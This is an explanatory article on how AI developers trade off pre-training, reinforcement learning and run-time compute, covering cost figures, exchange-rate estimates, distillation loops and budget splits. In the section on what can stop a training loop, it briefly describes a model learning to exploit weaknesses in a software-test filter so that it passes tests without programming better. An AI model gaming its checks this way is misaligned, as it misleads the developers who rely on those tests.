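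Generating six billion tokens costs $300,000 at Fable 5.1's public price of $50 per million output tokens. The model's size isn't public, but a model with 100 billion active parameters would use 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate that many tokens, only 0.02% of the pre-training compute in the earlier worked example. The price and compute figures leave out the tokens the agents read, and an agent in a large project can read far more than it writes.

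The project combined several of the methods above. The agents broke the theorem into smaller ones, and Lean checked each proof, so they could safely build on partial results. They also kept a plain-language description of every theorem, which helped them find and reuse each other's work. According to thezvi, a team of 1,000 agents running a later model, Fable 5.2, completed the proof faster, in 30 hours.

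Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the agents followed his proof closely. Translating this known argument took six billion tokens, but we can infer little from that about how many it would take to find a new one. OpenAI released two new results on prime numbers with GPT-6 Astra. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240. The company shared the proofs and shortened versions of the model's reasoning, but its announcement doesn't give the number of tokens or failed attempts. That number can't be inferred from the length of a proof, since a short one can come from a single lucky chain of reasoning or follow thousands of discarded ones.

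### Steep costs on a logarithmic axis

Companies often plot scores against run-time compute on a logarithmic axis. Critics object that a straight line on such a plot looks like steady progress, even though each equal gain requires multiplying the compute. In the table of attempts above, the first tenfold increase adds 28 points with 9 extra attempts, while the last adds 27 points with 900. On a linear axis, the same curve would rise steeply and then become almost flat.

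In an extreme example Toby Ord gives in the interview with 80,000 Hours, the preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the entire *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle. Ord's ten-year-old child can solve the same puzzle in a couple of minutes, and he thinks a person hired online would do it for less than $5.

A logarithmic axis is the natural choice for quantities that vary a thousandfold. It is misleading without numbers, as in OpenAI's original charts for o1, because readers can't work out how much more compute the next gain would take. Practice has improved since then. For example, OpenAI's cost chart for GPT-5.6 on Agents' Last Exam has a linear axis marked every $1,000, from zero to $4,000.

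Defenders of run-time scaling reply that costs have fallen quickly, so results that are very expensive today may soon be routine. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models from $75 to $25 per million output tokens between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after its general release. Companies can cut prices by accepting smaller profits, but some of the savings are technical. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that better low-level code for the company's chips lowered the cost of serving the models by 20%. An improved version of a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check made generation over 15% more efficient.

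Newer models also need fewer tokens for the same result. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort beat GPT-5.5 at high effort. On the Intelligence Index, GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's GPT-6 Astra at a cost of $1.01 per task instead of $6.24, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Dubois describes this kind of research as shifting the whole curve to the left.

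However, the price of a token can be a poor guide to the cost of a task. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same token prices as Opus 4.6 but cost 30% to 40% more per task. *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a small test of matching audio recordings to printed text. Opus 5 had a lower price per output token than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cost 21% more at its cheapest setting and 80% more at high effort because it produced 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Total spending can rise too. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) links falling prices to a more than 25-fold increase in token use within a year.

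Both sides are partly right, because cheaper tokens raise the score a user can get for a given budget but don't reduce the compute needed for each further gain. If the price of a token falls to a tenth, a user with the same budget can afford ten times as many attempts. In the worked example, that would raise the score from 33% to 55%, or from 55% to 82%. The next gain of that size would again require ten times as much compute.

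## How far can one kind of compute replace another?

A small model that thinks for a long time can sometimes match a larger one that answers quickly. Researchers usually compare training and run-time compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because both vary over huge ranges. Epoch AI estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that a model trained with a tenth as much compute needs around one order of magnitude more run-time compute to reach the same score. It also estimates that this trade works only over a limited range.

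A rate of 1 doesn't mean that a FLOP of training is worth a FLOP at run time, because the extra run-time compute recurs with every answer. Snell and colleagues therefore compared models at equal total compute. Suppose one model has M times as many parameters as another, and both train on the same text. If the developer keeps the smaller model and uses the saved compute on its answers, each answer can take

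M + 3 × (M − 1) × (pre-training tokens / run-time tokens)

times as much compute as before. The run-time tokens are all those the larger model would have generated in its lifetime, and the 3 is the ratio of 6N to 2N.

Their larger model was about 14 times the size of the smaller one. With 0.16 run-time tokens for every pre-training token, the formula multiplies the smaller model's compute per answer by about 258. With 22 run-time tokens, it multiplies it by only about 16. On competition mathematics, the smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions, especially with few run-time tokens. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, and its advantage grew as run-time tokens increased. The comparison somewhat favors the smaller model, because the team made 2,048 attempts at each question to judge its difficulty and didn't count that compute. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*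 (2025) derives a similar pattern from a simplified mathematical model, where extra run-time compute helps more than extra training if the task is easy enough and the scorer is good.

### Why the curves bend

A curve of equal performance joins all the combinations of training compute and run-time compute per answer that produce the same score. On logarithmic axes, this curve would be a straight line if the exchange rate between the two were constant. Real curves bend into an L shape because each kind of compute eventually stops helping if the other stays fixed.

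Overtraining shows the bend clearly. It means training a model with fewer parameters on more text, so that the model takes less compute to run. The table shows what a smaller model would need to match Chinchilla's loss, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Run-time compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
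| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 times | 1/2 |
| 23 billion | 9.5 trillion | 2.3 times | 1/3 |
| 14 billion | 137 trillion | 20 times | 1/5 |

Halving the model's size takes relatively little extra text, but cutting it to a fifth takes an enormous amount. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the loss from having so few parameters already exceeds the target. These limits are approximate, since the last row goes far beyond the runs used to fit the formula.

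*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) calls the useful part of such a curve the "span of efficient exchange". Within it, cutting one kind of compute by 1% requires less than about 6% more of the other. On the Chinchilla curve, the span ends at about 15 billion parameters. The 6% limit is arbitrary, but the curve is so steep near that point that a 10% limit would move the end only to about 14 billion.

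Run-time compute can also be reduced only so far. A model has to make at least one attempt, for example, so once it succeeds on the first, better training can't save any more attempts. Conversely, extra attempts stop saving training compute once the remaining problems are ones the model can't solve however many times it tries.

### Hex and the early estimates

An early measurement came from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a grid of hexagons. Jones (2021) trained programs modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, in which a neural network suggests moves and a tree search tries out continuations. Each new position in the search requires another run of the network. With ten times the training compute, a program played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position. That makes c about 1.18. Training and search can replace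 each other because a well-trained network suggests strong moves that a weaker one finds only through search.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended this work and found that the rate at which search could replace training depended on the standard of play. About 40 times as much search replaced ten times as much training among weak players, while about 13 times as much search replaced 40 times as much training among strong ones. At perfect play the tradeoff disappeared, because larger networks couldn't reach that level without search.

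They also estimated how far other techniques could stretch the trade.

| Technique | Training compute | Run-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Pruning (removing unimportant parameters) | 10 times more | 10 times less |
| Tree search in Hex | 40 times less | 40 times more |
| Many attempts, few of them checked | 10 times less | 28 times more |
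| Many attempts, all checked cheaply | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |

The last row is the least reliable because it relies on data from AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming model, and extends the fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics test, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected 10 to 100 times as much run-time compute to cut training compute about tenfold. They expected combinations of techniques to cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, since techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

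Their report appeared more than a year before o1. They couldn't measure the rate for chains of reasoning because models at the time either used them or didn't. Reasoning models with adjustable effort therefore provide a new test.

### The test on reasoning models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped published test results by the models' estimated training compute. The work was part of a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while the best trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

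The ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is very close to the result for Hex. Ruiloba Portilla gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a ratio of 25. This is probably a slip from "14 times". The article also gives the training figures as "10e24" and "10e25", which in standard notation mean 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The intended values are almost certainly 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, but the ratio is ten either way.

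The close match with Hex is partly luck. Each group covers about a threefold range of training compute, so the real gap between the models could be between 3-fold and 32-fold, which would put c between 0.8 and 2.3. The 14.4-fold figure also counts tokens, not FLOP. If the larger models had 3.2 times as many parameters, in line with the Chinchilla rule for ten times the compute, the smaller models would use only 4.6 times as much compute to generate 14.4 times as many tokens, and c would be about 0.7. The groups also mix models of different ages with different post-training.

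OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, so they make a cleaner comparison. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations that require tools, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that run-time compute replaces training best on harder tasks, but these results suggest the opposite, because the smaller model falls further behind when the larger one gains more from extra tokens, as it did on SciCode.

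Whether extra run-time compute seems able to make up for a smaller model can depend on the test. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using a well-chosen search method, beat one with 405 billion on two mathematics tests. In *OckBench* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B scored 21.5% with an average of 116,200 tokens per problem, while a much larger model from the same family scored 67.5% with 26,200. The larger model uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, so by the 2N rule the smaller model did more than twice as much arithmetic per problem, despite its lower score.

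Post-training affects the rate too, because it teaches a model to use long reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that on some benchmarks, a model without this training would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model. Reasoning models also differ in how much run-time compute they can use. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), a large Qwen3 model stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens per attempt, while the gpt-oss models kept improving up to their limits and overtook it.

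### Where replacement fails

Run-time compute can't replace knowledge that the model never stored. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, which they had to answer without a search engine. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer, it gave more wrong answers on one of the tests, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer when it thought for less time.

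A model may have stored a fact that it can't readily recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they couldn't reliably answer questions about 25% to 33%. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), this happens partly because writing down related facts leads the model to the right one.

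These findings are compatible because Calderon's team compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao's team mostly compared some thinking with more. A model can retrieve a fact with a little reasoning, but much more reasoning adds little. Developers make sure to include Wikipedia in training, so the storage figures would probably be lower for obscure facts that aren't in it.

On tasks without a reliable checker, a weak model may never match a strong one, however many attempts it makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed a basic set. Weaker models' programs were more likely to fail the thorough tests. Suppose 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, and a strong model is correct 85% of the time on its first attempt. The weak model can't reach 85% by making more attempts, because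 the basic tests can't separate its correct programs from the wrong ones that also pass. When wrong programs lost points, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

Even a perfect checker doesn't guarantee that a smaller model will save compute. In *LARK* (2026), models had to prove that small programs for AI chips were correct, and Lean checked the proofs. GLM 5.3, with 40 billion active parameters, proved 79% of the programs correct and read 466 million tokens per successful proof. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 16 billion active parameters, proved 25% and read 1.6 billion tokens per successful proof. DeepSeek still cost less per proof, at $39 against $73, because its tokens were cheaper.

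Steps that a model almost never gets right are especially hard to make up for with run-time compute. In the earlier example of a three-move chess puzzle, RL that raises the chance of finding each move from 4% to 50% cuts the attempts needed from about 16,000 to eight. Without that training, the model would need about 2,000 times as much run-time compute, unless something can check each move separately.

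Deadlines rule out some trades that would otherwise work. At the same generation speed, a chain of reasoning 14 times as long turns a 20-second answer into one that takes nearly five minutes. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a vote among parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy on mathematics problems 1.6 times faster than one long chain, although the long chain used its tokens more efficiently.

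### Turning run-time compute into training data

Distillation can turn run-time compute into training data. A developer runs a model with a lot of run-time compute, keeps the good results, and trains a model to produce them directly. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's solutions to train smaller models.

The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 and later generalised to other games as AlphaZero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop:

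1. The network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates which player will win.
2. A tree search uses these estimates to run 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, in about 0.4 seconds. It explores promising moves more often, so the number of visits to each move is usually a better guide than the network's first guess.
3. The program chooses a move based on those visits and keeps playing against itself until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner.
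4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its predictions get closer to the real results.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

If the network gives a good move a probability of 5% and the search makes 60% of its visits to that move, training raises that 5% towards 60%. The network will then rate the move highly in similar positions before any search, so the search can look further ahead.

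After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero's network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, without looking ahead. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 with a search running on 176 chips. Training had therefore produced a network that was nearly as strong as that earlier program but needed only one forward pass per move. But AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, so the network still hadn't learned everything the search could find. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes a similar loop for Hex and calls it expert iteration.

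RL on a language model works in much the same way, but it uses many attempts instead of a tree search, and a checker instead of the rules of Go. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time. Finding solutions to 10,000 such problems takes about a million attempts, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP at 10,000 tokens per attempt. If training on those solutions raises the success rate on new problems to 50%, the model needs 2 attempts per problem on average instead of 100. After about 10,000 more problems, this has saved as much compute as the search used.

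*Search-E1* (2026) applies the idea to a model that answers questions with a search engine. The method takes one of the model's successful attempts, preferably one with few searches, and removes the retrieved pages and the final answer. It shows the remaining outline to a frozen copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing the outline. The outline leaves out the answer because the model might otherwise learn to guess instead of searching.

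### What can stop the loop

The loop works only while the search finds something better than the model's first choice. As in GRPO, problems the model always or never solves are of little use. Training on the model's own solutions can also narrow the range of methods it tries, which makes the next search less productive.

Errors in the filter are more dangerous here than in a single answer because the model is trained on them. The rules of Go always identify the winner, but software tests sometimes accept faulty programs. Stroebl and colleagues warn that such mistakes contaminate the training data and that a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in the filter. A later round of search would then start from a model that is better at passing the tests but no better at programming.

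The loop also can't discover an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, without an outside source. Go provides an endless supply of new positions where the same skills are useful, but a developer who wants a generally capable model has to find suitable problems and checkers in many fields.

Cheaper run-time compute makes the loop easier to afford. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, although a weighted average without one outlying group gives a factor of 27. These data don't show how many times companies have repeated the loop or how much each round still adds.

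## How should a fixed budget be divided among the three?

Many mixtures of training and run-time compute can reach the same score, and the one that takes the least compute overall depends on how much people will use the model. As of December 2026, nobody has published a formula that covers all three kinds of compute at the scale of the leading models, so most of the evidence comes from comparing two at a time.

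### Counting the compute for use

The Chinchilla law gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and ignores everything that happens afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem round. They fixed the loss that a developer wants and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its lifetime:

6N × (training tokens) + 2N × (tokens served)

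Served tokens include both the model's input and its output. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text reaches that quality with 1.7 × 10²² fewer FLOP, a saving of 17%.

Those figures imply that the smaller model's extra training takes about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP. The smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOP in serving over 2 trillion tokens, so it makes up for the extra training after roughly 600 billion tokens. A developer who expects to serve fewer tokens than that should train the larger model.

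The savings depend on a formula that researchers had fitted mostly to models trained on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. To test it at higher ratios, Sardana's team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Only the smallest model reached the highest ratio. Its loss was still falling there, but more slowly than a fit to ordinary ratios predicted, so the savings from very small models are probably somewhat overstated. The team saw no sign of a minimum size below which a model can't catch up with a larger one. Such a minimum could still exist, because a loss that is still falling can level off before it reaches the larger model's.

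### Many attempts at each question

Sardana's formula assumes that the model answers each question once. Roberts and colleagues added the number of attempts, k, in what they call the Train-to-Test law:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᵍ

L is now the loss on a task's correct answers, based on the chance that at least one of the k attempts is right. The developer chooses N, D and k to minimize L within two limits. Training compute, 6ND, must fit the training budget, and run-time compute per token served, 2Nk, must fit the run-time budget.

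The second limit is what makes small models attractive. If the developer uses the whole run-time budget, k equals that budget divided by 2N, and the last term becomes

G × (2N / run-time budget)ᵍ,

which grows with N. Under the Chinchilla law, a larger model has one disadvantage, which is that the training budget covers less text. Here it also gets fewer attempts, so the best size is smaller and the best amount of text larger.

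The team fitted the law to the 106 small models and eight tasks described earlier. They also fitted a second version that predicts accuracy directly and allows some problems to be harder than others. Both versions favoured heavy overtraining. The table compares, on five of the tasks, the best overtrained model with the best one from the usual Chinchilla range. Every model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a run-time budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token.

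| Task | Best overtrained model | Best Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Arithmetic in steps | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |
| Easy science questions | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

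The run-time budget is enough for 27 attempts by the 37-million-parameter model but only one by the 901-million-parameter model. The training budget is enough to train the smaller model on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, compared with the usual 20. Models trained beyond the usual ratio did best on all eight tasks, although a few of the scores are so low that the comparison is weak evidence of useful ability.

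Two checks make the result more credible. When the team fitted the law to only the 85 models trained on ordinary amounts of text, it predicted the results of the 21 overtrained models with an average error of 2.8%. The version that predicts accuracy had an average error of 8.4%, and both versions were somewhat too optimistic. The team then fine-tuned the models on the three tasks that came with training questions. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% and the best Chinchilla-style model 57.6%. Fine-tuning raised the best model size a little, which is consistent with other researchers' finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but the best size was still far below Chinchilla's.

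The law counts a success whenever any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the right one. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, reviews evidence of this kind and finds three recurring problems: researchers count success before the system has chosen an answer, use information that a working system won't have, and leave out some of the costs. The first problem applies to this law. With an unreliable checker, 27 attempts by a weak model would help much less, and the best model would be larger. The law also treats the training and run-time budgets as separate. A developer can use it to choose which model to build once both budgets are fixed, but not to divide one sum between them.

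### Pre-training against reinforcement learning

For pre-training and RL, the best evidence comes from the chess experiment by Shen and colleagues. They ran RL on 36 pre-trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and fitted this law to the share of puzzles solved in one attempt:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score when C_RL equals C_ref. It depends only on the pre-training loss L and rises as L falls. The slope g in the second term is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It is steeper for models pre-trained on more tokens and, to a lesser extent, for larger models.

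Suppose one model scores 20% with a reference amount of RL compute and gains 3 points per tenfold increase, while a model with more pre-training scores 30% and gains 5. They would score 17% and 25% with a tenth of the reference amount, and 23% and 35% with ten times the reference amount. More pre-training raises the score and makes later RL more productive.

To find the best split, the team combined this law with a Chinchilla-style formula for the loss and searched through divisions of each budget. The predicted best share for RL rose from about 20% of total compute, at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice, to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was. The trend was similar in the actual runs. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

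Under this law, doubling RL compute always adds the same amount to the score, about 0.3 × g, where g is the slope. Doubling RL from 1% of the budget takes only another 1% of the budget from pre-training, but doubling it from a third cuts pre-training compute in half. The best split is where the gain from more RL balances the harm from less pre-training. As the budget grows, further pre-training lowers the loss less and less, while g keeps growing with the amount of text, which is why the best split shifts towards RL.

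The law predicted held-out runs to within about 2 percentage points on average. When the team left out every run of the largest model and predicted them from the remaining runs, the error grew to nearly 5 points, which is a reason for caution about extending the trend to models a thousand times larger. The score changes very little near the best split, so missing it by a few percent of the budget barely lowers the score.

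Shen's team repeated part of the experiment with ordinary text. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 versions along the way, starting at 10 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and the same RL on mathematics problems. As in chess, versions with lower loss scored higher after RL, and the slope rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. But all 14 versions were the same size, and the team didn't work out the best split for them, so the figures of 20% and 28% apply only to chess.

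### What could change the RL share

The 20% to 28% is a share of arithmetic, and RL uses chips inefficiently. In the Olmo 3 run, each FLOP of RL took about twenty times as much chip time as a FLOP of pre-training. At that rate, an RL stage with a quarter of the arithmetic would take nearly nine-tenths of the chip time. When each percentage increase in RL compute brings the same gain, a higher price per FLOP reduces how much RL compute is worth buying but leaves the best share of spending about the same. A developer who pays for chips by the hour would therefore spend only about a quarter of the chip time on RL, which would be less than 2% of the arithmetic.

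The best split between pre-training and RL also depends on how people will use the model. In the chess experiment, RL mainly improved first attempts, while extra pre-training often did more to raise the chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. A developer should therefore move compute from RL to pre-training if the model will make many attempts and a program can check the answers, but put more into RL if the model is a chatbot that answers once.

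*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Nishil Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) models the whole training sequence mathematically and gives a less simple answer than the chess law. It simplifies each stage into a problem that can largely be solved by hand. In the model, pre-training finds the useful directions in noisy data. Fine-tuning then corrects a simple classifier after every decision, though some of the labels are wrong. RL rewards the classifier only if it gets a whole series of decisions right, so rewards are rare at first unless the earlier stages have made it fairly accurate.

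In this model, the best split depends on the quality of the labels and the total budget. RL's best share is larger when the labels are noisier, and as the budget grows, that share can rise over one range and fall over another. The model is far simpler than a language model, so these results don't predict the best split for language models, but they show that a share that rises over one range of budgets, as in chess, won't necessarily keep rising.

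Developers can also combine the stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* compares the usual sequence of stages with a unified method that mixes mid-training data into the RL updates. On puzzles, the unified method did better at small and large budgets, but the usual sequence was sometimes better at medium ones. The best share of the budget for RL therefore depends partly on the training method.

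### Why only one law departs from Chinchilla

Under the Train-to-Test law, the best model is much smaller than Chinchilla's rule implies. In the chess experiment, the best balance between model size and amount of training text didn't differ systematically from the one that minimises pre-training loss alone. The two results are compatible because only the Train-to-Test law counts the compute used to run the model. Each attempt takes 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters, so a developer who expects many attempts has a reason to keep the model small. In the chess experiment, Shen's team counted only training compute and tested every model with the same number of attempts, whatever its size.

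RL also involves running the model, since it has to generate rollouts, and each rollout takes more compute with a larger model. But RL took less than a third of the budget, and larger models also improved slightly faster under it. These effects favor opposite model sizes and were too weak to change the best size noticeably. A developer who plans to serve the model widely should therefore start from the overtrained design and use the chess result as a guide to dividing the training budget.

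### The case for equal spending

Ege Erdil considered a company's whole budget in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Leading models were then trained on around 10 trillion tokens, at three times as much compute per token. Training and serving therefore took similar amounts of compute, which looked like an odd coincidence. Erdil argued that it was what an efficient company should aim for. The argument has four premises:

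1. A company can reach the same quality with more training and less run-time compute, or the reverse.
2. Near the amounts that companies use, ten times as much of one replaces about ten times as much of the other.
3. The company wants to supply its answers, at a given quality, with as little total compute as possible.
4. It can move compute freely between training and serving, and it knows the demand in advance.

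Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving. By the second premise, it can train with 10 units and serve the same answers with 10, which reduces the total from 101 to 20. This is the lowest total on the same curve, because any further shift between training and serving adds more compute to one than it removes from the other.

The result doesn't require an exact one-for-one trade. Let c be the number of orders of magnitude of run-time compute that one order of magnitude of training saves. Raising training compute by 1% then saves about c% of run-time compute. This is worth doing until 1% of the training compute equals c% of the run-time compute, so at the best split

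training compute = c × run-time compute,

and training's share of the total is c/(1 + c). The rough estimates for reasoning models in the last section ran from 0.7 to 2.3, which gives training between 41% and 70%. For one side to be ten times the other, c would have to be 0.1 or 10.

The number of customers doesn't appear in this formula. If c is 1 and demand grows a hundredfold, the company should use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for each answer, so total training and serving compute both grow tenfold. A larger budget should likewise go to both training and serving. Epoch AI points out that when c is 1, doubling the compute for both quadruples the work the models can do, because the company runs models that are twice as efficient on twice as much hardware.

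The first premise is the weakest, as Erdil acknowledged. Each way of saving run-time compute eventually stops working, and a company that has used them all may still need most of its compute for serving. The fourth premise is also optimistic, because a company may train a model that turns out worse than a competitor's and serve very few answers with it. That risk is a reason to commit less compute to training than the formula implies. The third premise leaves out the value of reaching a quality that no amount of run-time compute could give the older model. A company racing for the best model may therefore train far beyond the point that minimises its compute. The argument is best read as a reason to expect training and serving compute to stay within a factor of ten of each other, not as a forecast of a 50:50 split.

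### When extra training pays for itself

The example model from the first section makes the choice concrete. It has 100 billion parameters, took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, and uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a long answer. Suppose its developer wants answers as good as the model would give with ten times as much reasoning. Longer reasoning adds 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to every answer. If c is 1, the developer could instead train a new model with ten times the compute and keep each answer at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. That adds 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP once. The break-even number of answers is

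5.4 × 10²⁵ / 1.8 × 10¹⁶ = 3 billion.

A service that gives 300 million long answers a day gets there in ten days. The table repeats the calculation for other exchange rates.

| c | Run-time compute that matches ten times the training | Break-even number of answers | At 300 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 6.7 billion | 22 days |
| 1 | 10 times | 3 billion | 10 days |
| 1.18 | 15 times | 1.9 billion | 6 days |
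| 2.3 | 200 times | 140 million | 11 hours |

Extra training for a popular model soon takes less total compute than longer reasoning at any of these rates, but longer reasoning takes far less for a research group that needs a few thousand very good answers.

The developer can also raise both training compute and compute per answer. At 3 billion answers, with c at 1, raising only one of them, whichever it is, takes a total of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising both about 3.2-fold gives the same quality for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 43% less. Training and serving then take equal amounts of compute, as expected from Erdil's argument.

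RL can break even much sooner, at least at first. At the rate in Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, matching a tenfold increase in run-time compute takes 100 times as much RL compute. The example model's RL run used only 5 × 10²² FLOP, so a 100-fold increase adds about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Run-time savings offset that after 280 million answers, or about one day of service. The next 100-fold increase adds 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and takes 28 billion answers, or about three months, to offset. A developer with a small RL stage should therefore enlarge it before spending compute on a much bigger pre-training run, but stop well short of the second 100-fold increase. Ord's rate is approximate, so these break-even times are rough.

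Three things can move these break-even points. The first is the share of questions that need the better answer, because a developer can save long reasoning for hard questions but has to pay for extra training in full. If only 1% of questions need the better answer, the bigger training run pays off after 300 billion questions instead of 3 billion. The second is how soon a newer model replaces this one, because training has to pay for itself before then. The third is which costs are counted, and the totals should include everything that differs between the options. Emadi counts the cost of building a checker, testing different configurations and maintaining the system, and notes that a company deciding how to use an existing model may treat the pre-training it has already paid for as sunk. In that case only further training counts, and longer reasoning looks better up to a larger number of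 questions.

### All three together

The best-known public estimate for the full three-way split is an admitted guess by Reiner Pope, co-founder of the chip company MatX. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that a third each for pre-training, RL and serving is a good ballpark. He reasoned that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest where the two are about equal. Patel asked why serving shouldn't get half, with a quarter each for the two kinds of training. Pope replied that this was equally valid and that the difference was small.

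Pope then used the guess to estimate how much text a leading model should be trained on. A model that serves 50 million tokens a second for two months generates roughly 200 trillion tokens. After allowing for how inefficiently chips generate text, Pope concluded that pre-training should also use about 200 trillion. That is about 100 times the 2 trillion that Chinchilla's rule gives for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Patel had heard a rumour of 150 trillion training tokens, which is close to Pope's estimate. But the traffic, the model's size and its lifetime were also guesses.

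The equal-spending rule can replace the assumption of equal thirds. If every tenfold increase in a given kind of compute adds a fixed amount to the score, each kind's share of the budget should be proportional to the amount it adds. If pre-training and run-time compute are equally effective, in line with a c of 1, and RL is half as effective, in line with Ord's rate, the shares are 40% for pre-training, 20% for RL and 40% for run-time compute. RL then gets a third of the training budget, which is not far above the best share in chess, but the two figures rest on such different evidence that the agreement may be luck.

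That calculation assumes that each kind of compute adds to the score independently, but RL changes the return on run-time compute in at least two ways. It teaches a model to use longer reasoning, which raises the return, and it makes the first attempt more reliable, which lowers the return on making many attempts. A three-way law would need terms for both effects, and none of the published laws has them. Roberts's law has no term for RL, and the team lists post-training as future work. The chess law has no term for run-time compute, and neither does Patel and colleagues' model of the training stages.

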